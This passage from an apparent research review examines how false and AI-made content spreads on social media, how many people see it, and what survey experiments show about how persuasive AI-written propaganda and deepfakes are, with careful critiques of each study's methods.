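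How widely a post spreads can explain how fast it spreads. A post that ends up with 20,000 retweets will generally reach its thousandth sooner than one that stops at 1,100, whether or not it is true.

Juul and Ugander also tried their matching procedure on another set of Twitter cascades, which contained videos, pictures, news and petitions. Earlier researchers had reported that petitions spread through longer chains than other content. The differences remained after matching, which shows that the procedure can detect real differences in how things spread. That makes its finding of almost no difference between true and false news more credible.

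They explain the result with models borrowed from the study of epidemics. Suppose that everyone who shares a story stays interested for a while, during which others may pick it up from them, and then loses interest. Let p be the chance that the next thing to happen is a new share, and 1 − p the chance that someone loses interest instead. A cascade of s users needs exactly s − 1 new shares and s losses of interest before it dies, so every particular order of events that produces it has the same probability:

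p^(s − 1) × (1 − p)^s

A more infectious story has a higher p, which makes large cascades more likely. But among cascades of the same size, p doesn't affect how likely each shape is, because the order of events determines the shape and every order is equally likely whatever p is. With three users, for example, either both sharers copy the original or the second sharer copies the first. In this model each pattern has a 50% chance, however infectious the story is. Juul's *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* explains the reasoning and reports simulations that agree with it.

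True and false stories probably spread in much the same way, except that people are more willing to pass on the false ones. They need not be much more willing. Every user in a cascade except the original poster joined by retweeting, so false stories, with an average cascade of 43 users, get 42 retweets for every 43 users, or about 0.98 per user. True stories, with an average cascade of 8.3 users, get about 0.88. Because each extra retweet can lead to more, an increase of about 11% in retweets per user is enough to make the average cascade five times as large.

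This refines the original finding rather than refuting it. Juul and Ugander agree that false cascades in the data are larger. They compared cascades of equal size to see whether any other differences remained. That comparison can show whether true and false stories spread in different patterns, but not which spread more readily.

The choice of remedy does change. If false stories depended on accounts with huge followings, or on unusually long chains, a platform could restrict those accounts or attach warnings to those chains. Ugander told Stanford News that such measures would slow true and false news equally. He prefers measures that make people less willing to share false stories in particular, such as prompting them to think about accuracy first.

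No true cascade had more than 1,649 users, so the matching excluded the false cascades with 10,000 or 40,000. Those are the ones that most people would have seen, and they may or may not have spread like the rest.

Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, found subtler differences in the same data. People share a cascade less as it gets older, and this decline is steeper for false rumours. They also share a story less the further it has travelled from the original post, but this decline is steeper for true rumours. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel take this as a sign of herding, in which users far down the chain go along with those before them instead of catching the error. They may be right, but these users may also simply share the outlook of the people they got the story from. Either way, the effect can't be large enough to change the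 overall shape of cascades much, or Juul and Ugander would have seen it.

Even though interest fades, false rumours aren't necessarily short-lived. In *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021) found that false cascades lasted about 150 hours on average and true ones about 72. Larger cascades probably last longer, so the greater size of false cascades may explain the difference.

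Any finding about the shape of a story's spread also involves some guesswork. Suppose Ann posts a story, Ben retweets it, and Carla sees Ben's retweet and retweets it too. Twitter's data show only that Carla retweeted Ann. Vosoughi and colleagues filled in the missing steps from lists of followers. They assumed that Carla got the story from Ben if she followed him but not Ann and retweeted after he did. But people also find posts through search and recommendations, and at least half of the "For You" feed on X now comes from accounts that the user doesn't follow.

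DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, rebuilt about 40,000 of the cascades under different assumptions. In some versions people mostly copied whoever had retweeted most recently, and in others they mostly copied users with many followers. Depth, breadth and structural virality changed drastically between versions, and no record of the true chains exists to show which is right. Counting the users in a cascade doesn't require reconstructing it, so the finding that false cascades are larger is better supported than claims about their shape, including Juul and Ugander's conclusion that the shapes match.

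A retweet is also poor evidence of belief. Bourbon and Murimi (2022), in *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion*, compare sharing to gossip, which people pass on for social reasons without much caring whether it is true. In Vosoughi and colleagues' data, replies to false stories contained 13% more words of disagreement than replies to true ones, although such words were rare in both. Some people who shared false stories may have been amused or appalled by them rather than convinced.

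### AI-made posts and other misleading posts

Research on how AI-made content spreads has mostly had to compare misleading content made with AI to misleading content made without it. Two groups have done this using posts on X to which users had written Community Notes. Their work can't show whether AI-made falsehoods spread better than the truth.

For *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) collected 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 with notes that other users had rated helpful. They used a language model, Gemma 3, to identify the posts whose notes described them as AI-generated, and found 6,024 (7.3%).

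On average, the AI-made posts got 40% more impressions (the number of times a post appears on a screen), 17% more reposts and 48% more likes than the others. But they contained more pictures and videos, which tend to attract more reposts, and they differed in subject and in who posted them. After adjusting for such differences, Drolsbach and colleagues estimated that AI-made posts got 12% more impressions, 16% more reposts and 19% more likes. So most of the raw advantage in impressions seems to come from the posts' subjects, their pictures and videos, and who posted them.

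The AI-made posts, which did well, dealt with entertainment more often than the other posts did (about 19% against 10%), and with politics and health less often. The model Gemma 3 rated how believable each post was, and put 77% of the AI-made posts in the lowest category, against 62% of the rest. That fits badly with the argument about convincing fakes. However, the researchers had told the model that every post was misleading, which may have lowered its ratings, and a model's rating can't replace asking the people who saw the post.

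Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, studied a larger and later collection of over 150,000 pairs of notes and posts about images or videos, running up to January 2026. They sorted the posts into real material with a misleading caption, edited material and AI-generated material. They also included posts whose notes had never been rated helpful, so "misleading" sometimes reflects one contributor's opinion.

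They added up each post's reposts, likes and replies and called it viral if the total put it in the top 1% for that month, with separate rankings for images and videos. Their "virality share" is then a ratio:

virality share = category's share of viral posts ÷ category's share of all noted posts

A value of 1 means that a category makes up the same share of viral posts as of posts overall. AI-generated images averaged 1.56. They made up 16.3% of the noted image posts, so they must have made up about 25% of the viral ones (0.163 × 1.56).

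| Noted posts | Share of all | Virality share | Implied share of viral posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, misleading caption | 60.2% | 0.91 | 55% |
| Images, edited | 23.3% | 1.02 | 24% |
| Images, AI-generated | 16.3% | 1.56 | 25% |
| Videos, misleading caption | 75.6% | 0.97 | 73% |
| Videos, edited | 9.3% | 1.13 | 11% |
| Videos, AI-generated | 12.8% | 1.25 | 16% |

The implied shares are approximate, and those for images add up to 104%, because the scores are averages over months in which the mix of posts was changing. Only about 20 of the roughly 2,000 noted image posts in an average month count as viral, so a score of 1.56 means that about five of them are AI-generated instead of the expected three. Any single month's score is therefore weak evidence, but AI-generated posts were over-represented in most months, so luck is an unlikely explanation. More than half of the viral posts still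 used real pictures or videos with misleading captions.

"Viral" also means something different here than in the work on cascades. Likes are much more common than reposts (about seven times as common in Drolsbach and colleagues' data), so a total that combines them mostly counts likes. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated posts got few reposts and replies relative to their likes, while posts with misleading captions provoked more discussion. An AI-generated picture could therefore enter the top 1% because many people liked it, even if few reposted or replied to it. Likes may still help a post spread if the platform shows popular posts to more people.

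Both studies depend on which posts volunteers choose to write notes about, much as the older research depends on fact-checkers. Few volunteers will bother to write a note on an obviously artificial picture that hardly anyone has seen. If they wait until such pictures become popular, the AI-generated posts with notes will be more viral than AI-generated posts in general.

The timing of the notes might also matter. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* reports sizeable drops in engagement once a post carries a helpful note. In Chrysidis and colleagues' data, AI-generated images received their first note after a median of 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for images with misleading captions. Those roughly two extra hours fall on the first day, when a post may still be gathering likes quickly, and neither study rules out that they account for part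 of the difference.

Even at face value, the advantage is modest compared with the volume of misleading posts made without AI. In Drolsbach and colleagues' sample, AI-made posts accounted for about 10% of all impressions. If each had done only as well as a comparable post made without AI, total impressions for all the misleading posts would have been about 1% lower. That estimate assumes that someone would have posted something similar anyway, which is often untrue according to the argument about mass production.

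## How many people see false and AI-made content

To learn how many people see false content, researchers need a record of what people open or scroll past, not just what they repost. Much of the evidence comes from web browsing data.

### Browsing around three US elections

For each of the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, researchers recorded the web browsing of more than 1,000 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. The recording ran from four weeks before election day to one week after. The researchers then counted how many people had opened at least one source on a list of untrustworthy ones.

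The share of US adults who visited an untrustworthy website fell between the 2016 and 2020 elections, and again by 2024. Andrew Guess and colleagues found that 44.3% had visited one in 2016. Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*, followed the same method closely and found 26.2% in 2020. Bruns (2026), in *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites*, gives a figure of about 16% for 2024, taken from a conference talk by Dahlke.

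The people who visited untrustworthy sites in 2020 also did so less often than in 2016, averaging 22.8 visits instead of 32.1, and the average visit lasted 39 seconds instead of 64. Averaged over all adults, visits fell from about 14 per person to about 6. Even so, Moore and colleagues estimate that nearly 68 million Americans made 1.5 billion visits to these sites during the five weeks studied in 2020.

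Estimates of how many people visit fake news sites depend on which sites researchers count. Guess and colleagues used a list of 490 sites in 2016. Many such sites close within months, so Moore and colleagues added NewsGuard's database, which is updated weekly, and ended up with 1,796. A longer list should catch more visits, which makes the fall between 2016 and 2020 more striking. For the years 2016 to 2018, one team found that fewer Americans were visiting fake news sites, while another found little change. Moore and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the two teams used different lists.

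Another change of method may instead exaggerate the fall. Moore and colleagues included browsing on phones and tablets, where 13% of people opened a listed site, compared with 34.2% on computers. If the 2016 figure of 44.3% comes mostly from computers, it is fairer to compare it with the 34.2%, which makes the fall about 10 percentage points rather than 18.

The data did not support either of the two explanations tested for the decline. Visits to ordinary news sites held steady, so Americans had not given up on online news in general. They had not started checking facts more often either, since the share who visited a fact-checking site fell from 25.3% to 13.1%.

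Most of the decline was among people with liberal news diets. Among the tenth of people with the most conservative news diets, 85.2% visited an untrustworthy site in 2016, and the share in 2020 was not significantly different. The share of adults over 65 who visited one fell from 56.2% to 37.4%, but they remained about twice as likely to do so as adults under 30.

*Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* covers 1,069 adults and 6 million visits. It found that the gaps in exposure between age groups and between parties had narrowed by 2024. Fewer people visited untrustworthy sites than before, but those who did went more often.

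In that study, the researchers counted AI-made sites with a separate list, so the 16% doesn't include them. These sites reached more people in 2024 than in 2020 but made up only a small part of all exposure to untrustworthy sites, and no age group or party stood out among their visitors. The increase is not surprising, since the public had few tools for generating a whole news site in 2020. Some sites on the list may have published human writing in 2020 and switched to AI later.

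The finding supports the sceptics' view that a larger supply of false content does not bring a larger audience. AI made it much cheaper to fill a website with articles, yet a smaller share of Americans visited untrustworthy sites. However, a list of AI-made sites includes only those that somebody has noticed, and AI-made content can also appear elsewhere.

### What browser records miss

When someone scrolls through Facebook in a browser, the address stays the same, so the software records the visit but not the hundred posts the person saw. A false headline in one of those posts enters the data only if the person clicks through to the linked site, which few people do. The software also misses anything people see inside apps, including TikTok videos and private WhatsApp messages.

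These gaps matter more each year because people have moved from websites to apps. In 2016, 15.1% of visits to untrustworthy sites came shortly after a visit to Facebook. The share was 5.6% in 2020, and Bruns puts it at about 3% for 2024. Facebook may have become better at hiding links to such sites, or its users may see as many false headlines as before but click on them less often. The browser data would look the same in either case, so some of the fall from 44.3% to 16% may reflect a change in where people see false content.

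Aridor, Dekel and colleagues (2026), in *Digital News Consumption*, conclude that browser records miss most of the political content people see on their phones. They used data from an Android app that checks the screen every three seconds, and searched for more than 500 words and names connected with the 2024 election on the phones of several thousand Americans. News apps accounted for less than 1% of the times these words appeared, and social media for over thirty times as much.

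Their other main result is more favourable to the sceptics. On an average day of the campaign, the median person had an election-related word on screen for about 21 seconds, out of five and a half hours of phone use. Even that may be too high, since the keywords included ordinary words such as "debate" and "swing". The app's data can't separate true posts from false ones, but with so little election content of any kind, there can't be much that is false. This reasoning doesn't extend to health or the war in Ukraine, which the keywords didn't cover.

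### A few people see most of it

Exposure is also uneven, which averages don't show. Grinberg and colleagues (2019) found that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news during the 2016 election. People aged 65 and over were twice as likely to see fake news as people under 30.

The same pattern holds for health. *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited* (Lyons et al., 2026) tracked the web visits of 1,059 American adults for about four weeks in late 2023. The researchers rated 1,155 health sites by hand and judged 78 to have low credibility. Only 13% of participants visited any of those 78 sites, which accounted for about 3% of all visits to health sites. Participants averaged half a visit each to the low-credibility sites, and one person made 122.

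The University of Utah's *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults* says that the top 10% of participants made more than three-quarters (77%) of these visits. This probably means the top 10% of visitors, or about 14 people. Ten percent of all participants would be about 106 people, and only about 138 visited any such site. If 106 people had made 77% of the visits, the other 32 visitors would have made 23%, or nearly as many per person, which can't be right because one person made 122.

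These visitors mostly arrived from other sites of the same kind, not from search engines or social media, and people who already believed false health claims were more likely to be among them. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* reports that people who searched for an unreliable site by name ended up on one about 90% of the time, while people who searched for anything else did so less than 1% of the time. This is good evidence that people who search the web don't often land on unreliable sites by accident. It is weaker evidence about feeds, where a platform chooses what to show.

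The most direct evidence about feeds comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and gave academics data on 49 networks of deceptive accounts that it had removed. A network counted as deceptive if its members coordinated and hid who they were, even if their posts were true. Thirteen networks had strategic aims, such as influencing public debate, and the other 36 used American politics to attract clicks and make money. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured exposure from Meta's records of what appeared on each user's screen, rather than estimating it from likes or followers.

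Between June 2020 and February 2021, the networks' posts reached at least 37 million adult Facebook users in the United States, or 15% of them, and 3 million on Instagram. Three of the 49 networks accounted for over 70% of the people reached. Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the conservative group Turning Point USA, ran the largest one on Facebook. The other two appear to have been run for profit, and one of them, based in Kosovo, had taken over a comedy page. Eight networks reached fewer than 1,000 Facebook users each.

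The successful networks depended on ordinary users to reshare their posts. Rally Forge's own accounts reached 1.3 million people directly, but reshares by users unconnected to the firm brought the total to 13.4 million. Only about 6% of the Facebook users who saw posts from any network reshared one. An operator who uses AI to write ten times as many posts still needs people to reshare them, and the difference between 13 million viewers and fewer than 1,000 suggests that few operators achieve this.

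On Facebook, 1% of users accounted for 55% of all views of the networks' posts, and on Instagram 1% accounted for 96%. These shares depend both on how many people saw any of the posts and on how unevenly views were spread among those who did. Only 1.85% of Instagram users saw any, so even if they had all seen the same number, 1% of users would have accounted for 54% of views. On Facebook, where 14.6% of users saw at least one, an even split would have given 1% of users about 7% of views. Views were therefore much more uneven among Facebook's viewers than comparing 55% with 96% suggests.

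Even the heaviest viewers on Facebook saw few of the networks' posts. The posts appeared on screens about 175 million times in nearly eight months, and the top 1% of users, some 2.5 million people, saw about 38 each. Among study participants who saw any of this content in the weeks before the election, it made up 0.3% of the political posts they saw.

These are minimum figures, because Meta can only report the networks it caught, it hadn't kept all the data, and the count leaves out comments, which Rally Forge used heavily. The networks also predate the public release of the AI tools that would now write such posts.

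### A quarter of TikTok posts

Figures from European fact-checkers seem very different. SIMODS, a project led by Science Feedback, measures how much of the content on six large platforms is misleading in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Its *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, published in 2026, covers October 2025. About 25% of the TikTok posts it counted were misleading, and about 24% of those misleading posts contained AI-made images or video.

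The researchers searched each platform for about 100 keywords per language on the Ukraine war, climate change, health, migration and national politics. LinkedIn also supplied a random sample of posts. After a language model removed irrelevant material, the researchers drew posts at random, weighted by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be drawn as one with 10,000. Fact-checkers then judged the posts until they had about 500 relevant ones for each platform in each country. A second fact-checker independently judged a fifth of them, and the two agreed 85% of the time.

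Multiplying the two TikTok figures gives the share of counted posts that were both misleading and partly AI-made:

0.25 × 0.24 = 0.06, or about 6%

| Platform | Misleading posts | Share of those with AI-made images or video | Misleading and AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 24% | 6.0% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 7% | 1.0% |
| X | 10.6% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
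| LinkedIn | 1.0% | none found | none found |

The percentages in the first column of figures are shares of the posts that were misleading, credible or impossible to verify (opinions, for example). This total excludes abusive posts and "borderline" ones, which support a misleading story without containing an outright falsehood. With both kinds included, about 19% of relevant TikTok posts were misleading, and about 4.5% were misleading and AI-made.

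The AI figures are uncertain because fact-checkers identified AI material by eye, so they will have missed the most realistic videos, and they didn't try to identify AI-written text. On the other hand, a false claim in a post with AI-made pictures doesn't necessarily depend on AI. One YouTube video in the sample shows a "Dr. Isabela Navarro", who doesn't exist, claiming that honey raises testosterone. A real person could have made the same claim on camera. Using an invented doctor may make the claim more convincing, and it certainly makes it cheaper to produce many such videos. Over half of the misleading AI-made posts on TikTok and YouTube were about health. Across all the platforms, only 16.5% of misleading AI-made posts carried a visible label.

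### Why the figure isn't a share of everything people see

Half of the keywords were neutral, such as "Zelensky" or "migrants". The other half were either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or mostly used in false claims, such as "climate scam". Fact-checkers tested the list beforehand and dropped any term from the second half whose first 20 results included no widely seen false post. This saved fact-checkers' limited time, but it means that, for that half, the researchers looked where they already knew there were falsehoods.

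Weighting by views solves part of the problem, because an obscure post that turns up under "climate scam" has little chance of entering the sample, however many such posts there are. But weighting can't add posts that the keyword search missed. A popular and accurate video about a rail strike or a school budget may contain none of the 100 terms, in which case it isn't counted among the credible posts.

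Some of the same researchers have tested how much the choice of keywords matters. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the first SIMODS measurement, in spring 2025, when the figure for TikTok was 20.1%. The uncertainty range was 17.9% to 22.6% when it reflected only chance in which posts were sampled. The researchers then repeatedly drew new sets of keywords at random from the original list, so that some terms dropped out and others counted twice, and the range widened to 12.6% to 25.5%. This shows only how much the result depends on individual terms. If the list as a whole leans towards contested subjects, every set drawn from it will lean the same way.

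TikTok's figure for misleading content rose from about 20% to 25% within a year, and YouTube's rose from about 8.5% to about 12%, while the other platforms' figures stayed broadly the same. TikTok and YouTube are also the two platforms that gave the researchers a new way to collect posts in time for the second measurement. TikTok's rise is therefore less certain than it looks, because misleading content may really have increased on both platforms, or the new source may have found different posts.

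The 25% average gives equal weight to four countries with very different rates, so it is not a figure for Europe as a whole. In the second measurement, about 39% of the French TikTok posts were misleading, compared with about 17% of the Spanish ones.

Above all, the sample leaves out entertainment, sport, cooking and everything else that isn't about public affairs, which is probably most of what people watch on TikTok. If, for example, posts of the kind the fact-checkers counted made up 10% of someone's feed, 2.5% of the feed would be misleading, and 0.6% would be both misleading and AI-made.

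### Different denominators

The 25% for TikTok, the 16% of Americans who visited an untrustworthy site and the 3% of health visits are shares of different things, so the differences between them don't mean that any of the studies is wrong. Participants in the health study opened about 9.7 million addresses in total, or some 9,200 each, and the visits that made up 3% of their health browsing were about 0.005% of everything they opened.

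| What researchers counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who visited an untrustworthy site (Moore and colleagues, 2020) | All adults | 26% |
| Visits to those sites (same study, calculated from its averages) | All website visits | about 0.09% |
| Visits to health sites with low credibility (Lyons and colleagues, 2023) | All visits to health sites | 3% |
| Views of deceptive networks' posts (Appel and colleagues, 2020) | Political posts seen by people who saw any | 0.3% |
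| Misleading TikTok posts, weighted by views (Science Feedback, 2025) | Misleading, credible and unverifiable posts in the sample | 25% |

Researchers also define falsehood differently. Browsing studies rate whole sites, while SIMODS rates individual posts, regardless of who published them. The most common misleading message in the European sample was that diet or natural remedies can treat major diseases, such as the claim that essential oils have been proven to cure cancer. Ordinary users and small accounts can post such claims without appearing on a list of untrustworthy sources, so a browsing study would miss nearly all of these posts.

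The studies also differ in place and time. The browsing studies are American and end in 2024, while the European figures are from 2025, when AI video was better and cheaper. No study has applied both methods in the same country and month, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the methods and how much from real differences.

One comparison avoids several of these problems. Lyons and colleagues recorded both the YouTube videos their participants watched and the websites they visited. About 10% of their health video views were of low-credibility content, compared with 3% of their visits to health sites in the same weeks. Part of the difference may be because the researchers had to rate videos individually but sites as a whole. Still, the 10% is close to Science Feedback's 12% for YouTube, so researchers in the two traditions get fairly close results when they study similar material.

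Exposure is almost certainly low as a share of everything people see. Budak and colleagues concluded this from older data, and nothing in the European figures contradicts it. But a small share of a very large number can still be a lot. If the TikTok user in the example above scrolls past 200 videos a day, 2.5% is five misleading videos a day, and 0.6% is about one that is also AI-made. By comparison, the average American adult made about six visits to untrustworthy sites in five weeks in 2020. The example uses invented numbers, and seeing a second of a video is not the same as visiting a website, but the comparison suggests that sceptics who rely on browsing studies may be underestimating how often users of video apps see false claims.

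The 25% also doesn't measure how many people are affected, because it is a share of views and a few heavy users may account for most of them. To find out, researchers would need to follow individual TikTok users and check what each of them saw. The app that Aridor and colleagues used follows individual users, and fact-checkers check content, but nobody has yet combined the two on a large scale.

Counts of likes and comments can't replace view counts, because they exaggerate the reach of misleading posts. Science Feedback found that, relative to their number of followers, accounts on X that repeatedly share misinformation got about ten times as many interactions per post as credible accounts, but only about five times as many views.

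### Whether concentration is reassuring

Sceptics usually find it reassuring that a few people see most of the false content, because those people were already inclined to believe it. The evidence on health sites fits this well, since visitors already believed more false claims and reached them from similar sites.

But a small group can cause some kinds of harm, as when a few thousand angry people riot. Moore and colleagues point out that although fewer people visited untrustworthy sites in 2020 than in 2016, those visits could have played a larger part in radicalising people or in events such as the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

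Views of false posts concentrated among a few people can do less harm or more than the same number spread widely, depending on how the effect builds up, which records of exposure don't show. For example, a million views could come from a million people who see one false post each, or from 10,000 people who see 100 each. If every view has the same small effect, the total is the same in both cases. If people stop being affected once they are convinced, the second case does less harm. If it takes dozens of posts to bring someone to the point of violence, or of giving up cancer treatment, all the serious harm is in the second case.

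Dahlke and Hancock (2025), in *Untrustworthy Website Exposure and Election Beliefs*, combined browsing records with surveys of 1,194 American adults around the 2020 election. Those who had visited untrustworthy sites were 17.3% more likely to believe that the certified winner hadn't won. The sites may have convinced them, or they may have visited the sites because they already distrusted elections.

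Appel and colleagues faced the same problem. They had enough data on two of the profit-seeking networks to compare people who had seen their posts with people who hadn't. Before any adjustment, those who had seen the posts were worse at telling true claims from false ones. Most of that difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for people's prior characteristics, including their politics, age and trust in the media. We would expect this if the posts simply reached people who were already poorly informed. However, Appel and colleagues warn that differences they couldn't measure might be hiding an effect or creating the appearance of one, and they don't claim to have shown that the posts were harmless.

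The people who visit false sites most often matter most to this question, but they are also the hardest to study. In a panel of 1,000 adults, the top 1% is ten people. Researchers can count the false sites those ten visit, but if one in a hundred such people went on to do something dangerous, the researchers would probably never see it.

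## Experiments with articles, images and videos

In survey experiments, researchers choose at random who sees a false story. This avoids the problem that people who see such a story on their own may already have believed it. The experiments discussed here use material that people can't interact with, such as an article, a picture or a recording.

Reports of these experiments often fail to distinguish three outcomes: whether readers realise that AI wrote an article, whether they believe its claim, and whether they change a wider attitude, such as support for sanctions. None of these follows from the others. For example, a reader may know that AI wrote an article and still find it convincing.

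### The pooled results, by medium

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a Swiss-based consortium of researchers, combined many such experiments in a meta-analysis. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026), the meta-analysis covers 60 effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants. AI-made text got higher ratings for accuracy and credibility in more recent studies. Scepticism towards false images and videos, including deepfakes, grew over time.

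Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), who both work with the panel, draw a bolder conclusion in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*. They call text the most immediate and persuasive risk from generative AI, and write that people now often find false machine-written text more believable than the truth. Their opening example, however, is an AI-made video of missiles falling on Tel Aviv, which a former French ambassador to Israel shared in March 2026. Fakes can therefore still fool some people, even in a more sceptical public.

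The outcomes in the meta-analysis are ratings of how accurate and credible people thought an item was. These ratings bear on whether people believe a claim, but they don't show whether anyone could tell that AI had made the item or whether it changed anyone's politics, so they don't support the word "persuasive".

The trends over time are also less reliable than they seem, because they compare different studies. An experiment from 2020 and one from 2025 probably used different software, topics and participants. If the later study used less plausible videos, ratings would fall even if nobody had become more sceptical. To tell whether people had become more sceptical, researchers would have to show the same clips to new participants every year or two. Valenzuela and Herasimenka add that most of the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe, and that people may behave differently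 when scrolling through a real feed.

### Telling that AI made an item

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports a December 2022 experiment in which people read a message about banning assault weapons and were then asked who had most likely written it. Few suspected AI, whether or not it had written the message. Of those who read a language model's message, 94.4% picked a human author of some kind, as did 94.7% of those who read a person's message.

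ChatGPT had been public for only days or weeks then, and many participants had probably never considered that a program might write such text. Readers today presumably suspect AI far more often. Suspicion alone doesn't make them better at telling AI writing from human writing, because it leads them to flag more of both as AI.

In a small test, *SynCred-Bench* (2026) had 20 university students judge 100 AI-made images mixed with 100 others, with five students judging each image. The students identified 60.2% of the AI-made images but also wrongly flagged 35.8% of the others. Using the majority view of the five students improved these rates only to 63.0% and 27.0%.

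Half the images in that test were AI-made, which makes the false alarms look less serious than they would be where AI images are rarer. If 100 of the 1,000 images in a feed were AI-made, someone flagging images at the students' individual rates would flag about 60 of those and about 322 of the 900 genuine ones. Only 16% of the flagged images would be AI-made. Twenty students are too few for precise figures, but anyone with roughly this level of skill who tried to reject AI images from such a feed would mostly reject genuine ones.

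Knowing that something was made by AI also gives people only limited protection from it. In two experiments with 1,223 participants in total, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that a misleading article written by AI influenced people's reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. Bai and colleagues cite a separate study by Gallegos and colleagues, who found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. This is not very surprising, since an argument for a carbon tax is equally good whoever wrote it. A label matters more for a photograph or a recording, whose value as evidence depends on a camera or microphone having recorded a real event.

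### Believing what an article claims

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) started from six real articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Russia or Iran. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US-Mexico border wall, and another that the United States had invented reports of a Syrian chemical attack.

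The researchers then had GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, write three articles on each topic. They gave it a sentence or two containing the original's main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects to show the style. They also summarized each original's main point in one plain sentence.

In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each participant rated how much they agreed with four of the six sentences without reading anything about them, then read articles on the other two topics and rated those sentences too. So for each topic, some participants had read an article and others hadn't.

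Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the claim. Agreement was 47.4% among those who read the original human-written propaganda and 43.5% among those who read a GPT-3 article, increases of 23 and 19 percentage points.

Most of GPT-3's shortfall came from a few bad articles. Two of the 18 did not contain the intended claim, and without them agreement rose to 45.6%, no longer distinguishable from agreement among people who read the original propaganda. Agreement reached 46.4% when the researchers wrote better instructions and cleaned up the examples. It reached 52.7%, higher than for the original propaganda, when they used those instructions and kept only the best of the three articles on each topic.

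The last figure overstates how effective GPT-3's articles were, because the researchers chose the "best" ones by looking at how participants had responded to them. If three articles are equally effective, one will still score highest by luck, and choosing it afterwards makes it look better than the others. The human propaganda had only one article per topic, so its figure was not inflated in this way. A propagandist could also use a survey to choose between drafts, but the winner would be a little less effective the next time.

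A rise of 19 points is very large for persuasion research, and the choice of topics probably explains much of it. Few Americans had an opinion about Saudi money and the border wall, and it isn't especially gullible to agree with an article when you have no other evidence on the subject. The result therefore applies better to "data voids", subjects with little other information available, which worry even some sceptics, than to subjects on which people have already made up their minds.

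The experiment doesn't show how long the new beliefs lasted. Goldstein and colleagues rightly told participants at the end that the articles came from propaganda sources and might be false, so a follow-up would also have measured the effect of that warning.

GPT-3 is now very old, but a later study suggests that the comparison with human propagandists holds outside the laboratory. *Generative propaganda* (2025) used articles from DC Weekly, a Russian-backed website that began using AI partway through the period studied. The site's choice of topics changed at the same time, so the researchers compared only articles about the invasion of Ukraine, drawn at random from before and after the site started using AI. Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, reports that the articles became no less credible or persuasive.

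In both studies, articles made with AI were about as persuasive to an individual reader as those propagandists were already writing. AI did save the propagandists labour, which matters to the argument about mass production.

### Whether a deepfake beats a headline

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested the common assumption that people believe video more readily than other media. They made their own deepfakes, in 2021 at the latest, with a professional actor and companies in the industry. Some participants saw an invented scandal as a deepfake video, while others got the equivalent story as an audio recording or a text headline.

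Adi Gaskell's *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?* reports that a deepfake video of a politician deceived 42% of those who saw it, compared with 44% for audio and 42% for a plain text headline. The video was no more deceptive than the headline, apparently because participants were judging whether the politician would do such a thing.

The deepfakes made people view their target, Elizabeth Warren, more negatively, but other forms of fake news and ordinary negative campaign ads had a similar effect, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

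These videos were crude by the standards of 2026, and an experiment from 2021 can't rule out that a better fake might now be more convincing than a headline. But viewers have also grown more suspicious of what they see, if the panel's meta-analysis is right. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) still judged that political deepfakes may be no more credible or persuasive than false text, though they noted how little evidence there was. Until someone repeats the comparison between video and text with current software, the claim that convincing video is uniquely dangerous rests mostly on intuition.

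### Changing a wider attitude

Bai and colleagues tested whether a message could change people's views on a policy, which is harder than getting them to accept an unfamiliar claim. They ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022. The first concerned a ban on smoking in public places, the second concerned a ban on assault weapons, and the third concerned one of four policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave.

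Participants rated their support from 0 to 100, read a message of roughly 200 to 300 words, and rated their support again. In the first two experiments, some people read one of 50 messages written by GPT-3 or its successor, GPT-3.5. Others read one of 50 messages written by ordinary people competing for a $100 prize for the most persuasive message. A third group read an AI message that a person had chosen from a set of five, and a control group read about an irrelevant topic, such as the history of skiing.

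Compared with the control group, the AI messages raised support by 3.6 points for the smoking ban, 1.8 for the weapons ban and 3.2 for the four other policies. The human messages raised it by 3.4 points for the smoking ban and 2.4 for the weapons ban, and the differences between the AI and human messages could easily be due to chance. Having a person choose the AI message seemed to add about 0.9 points on average, but this could also be due to chance.

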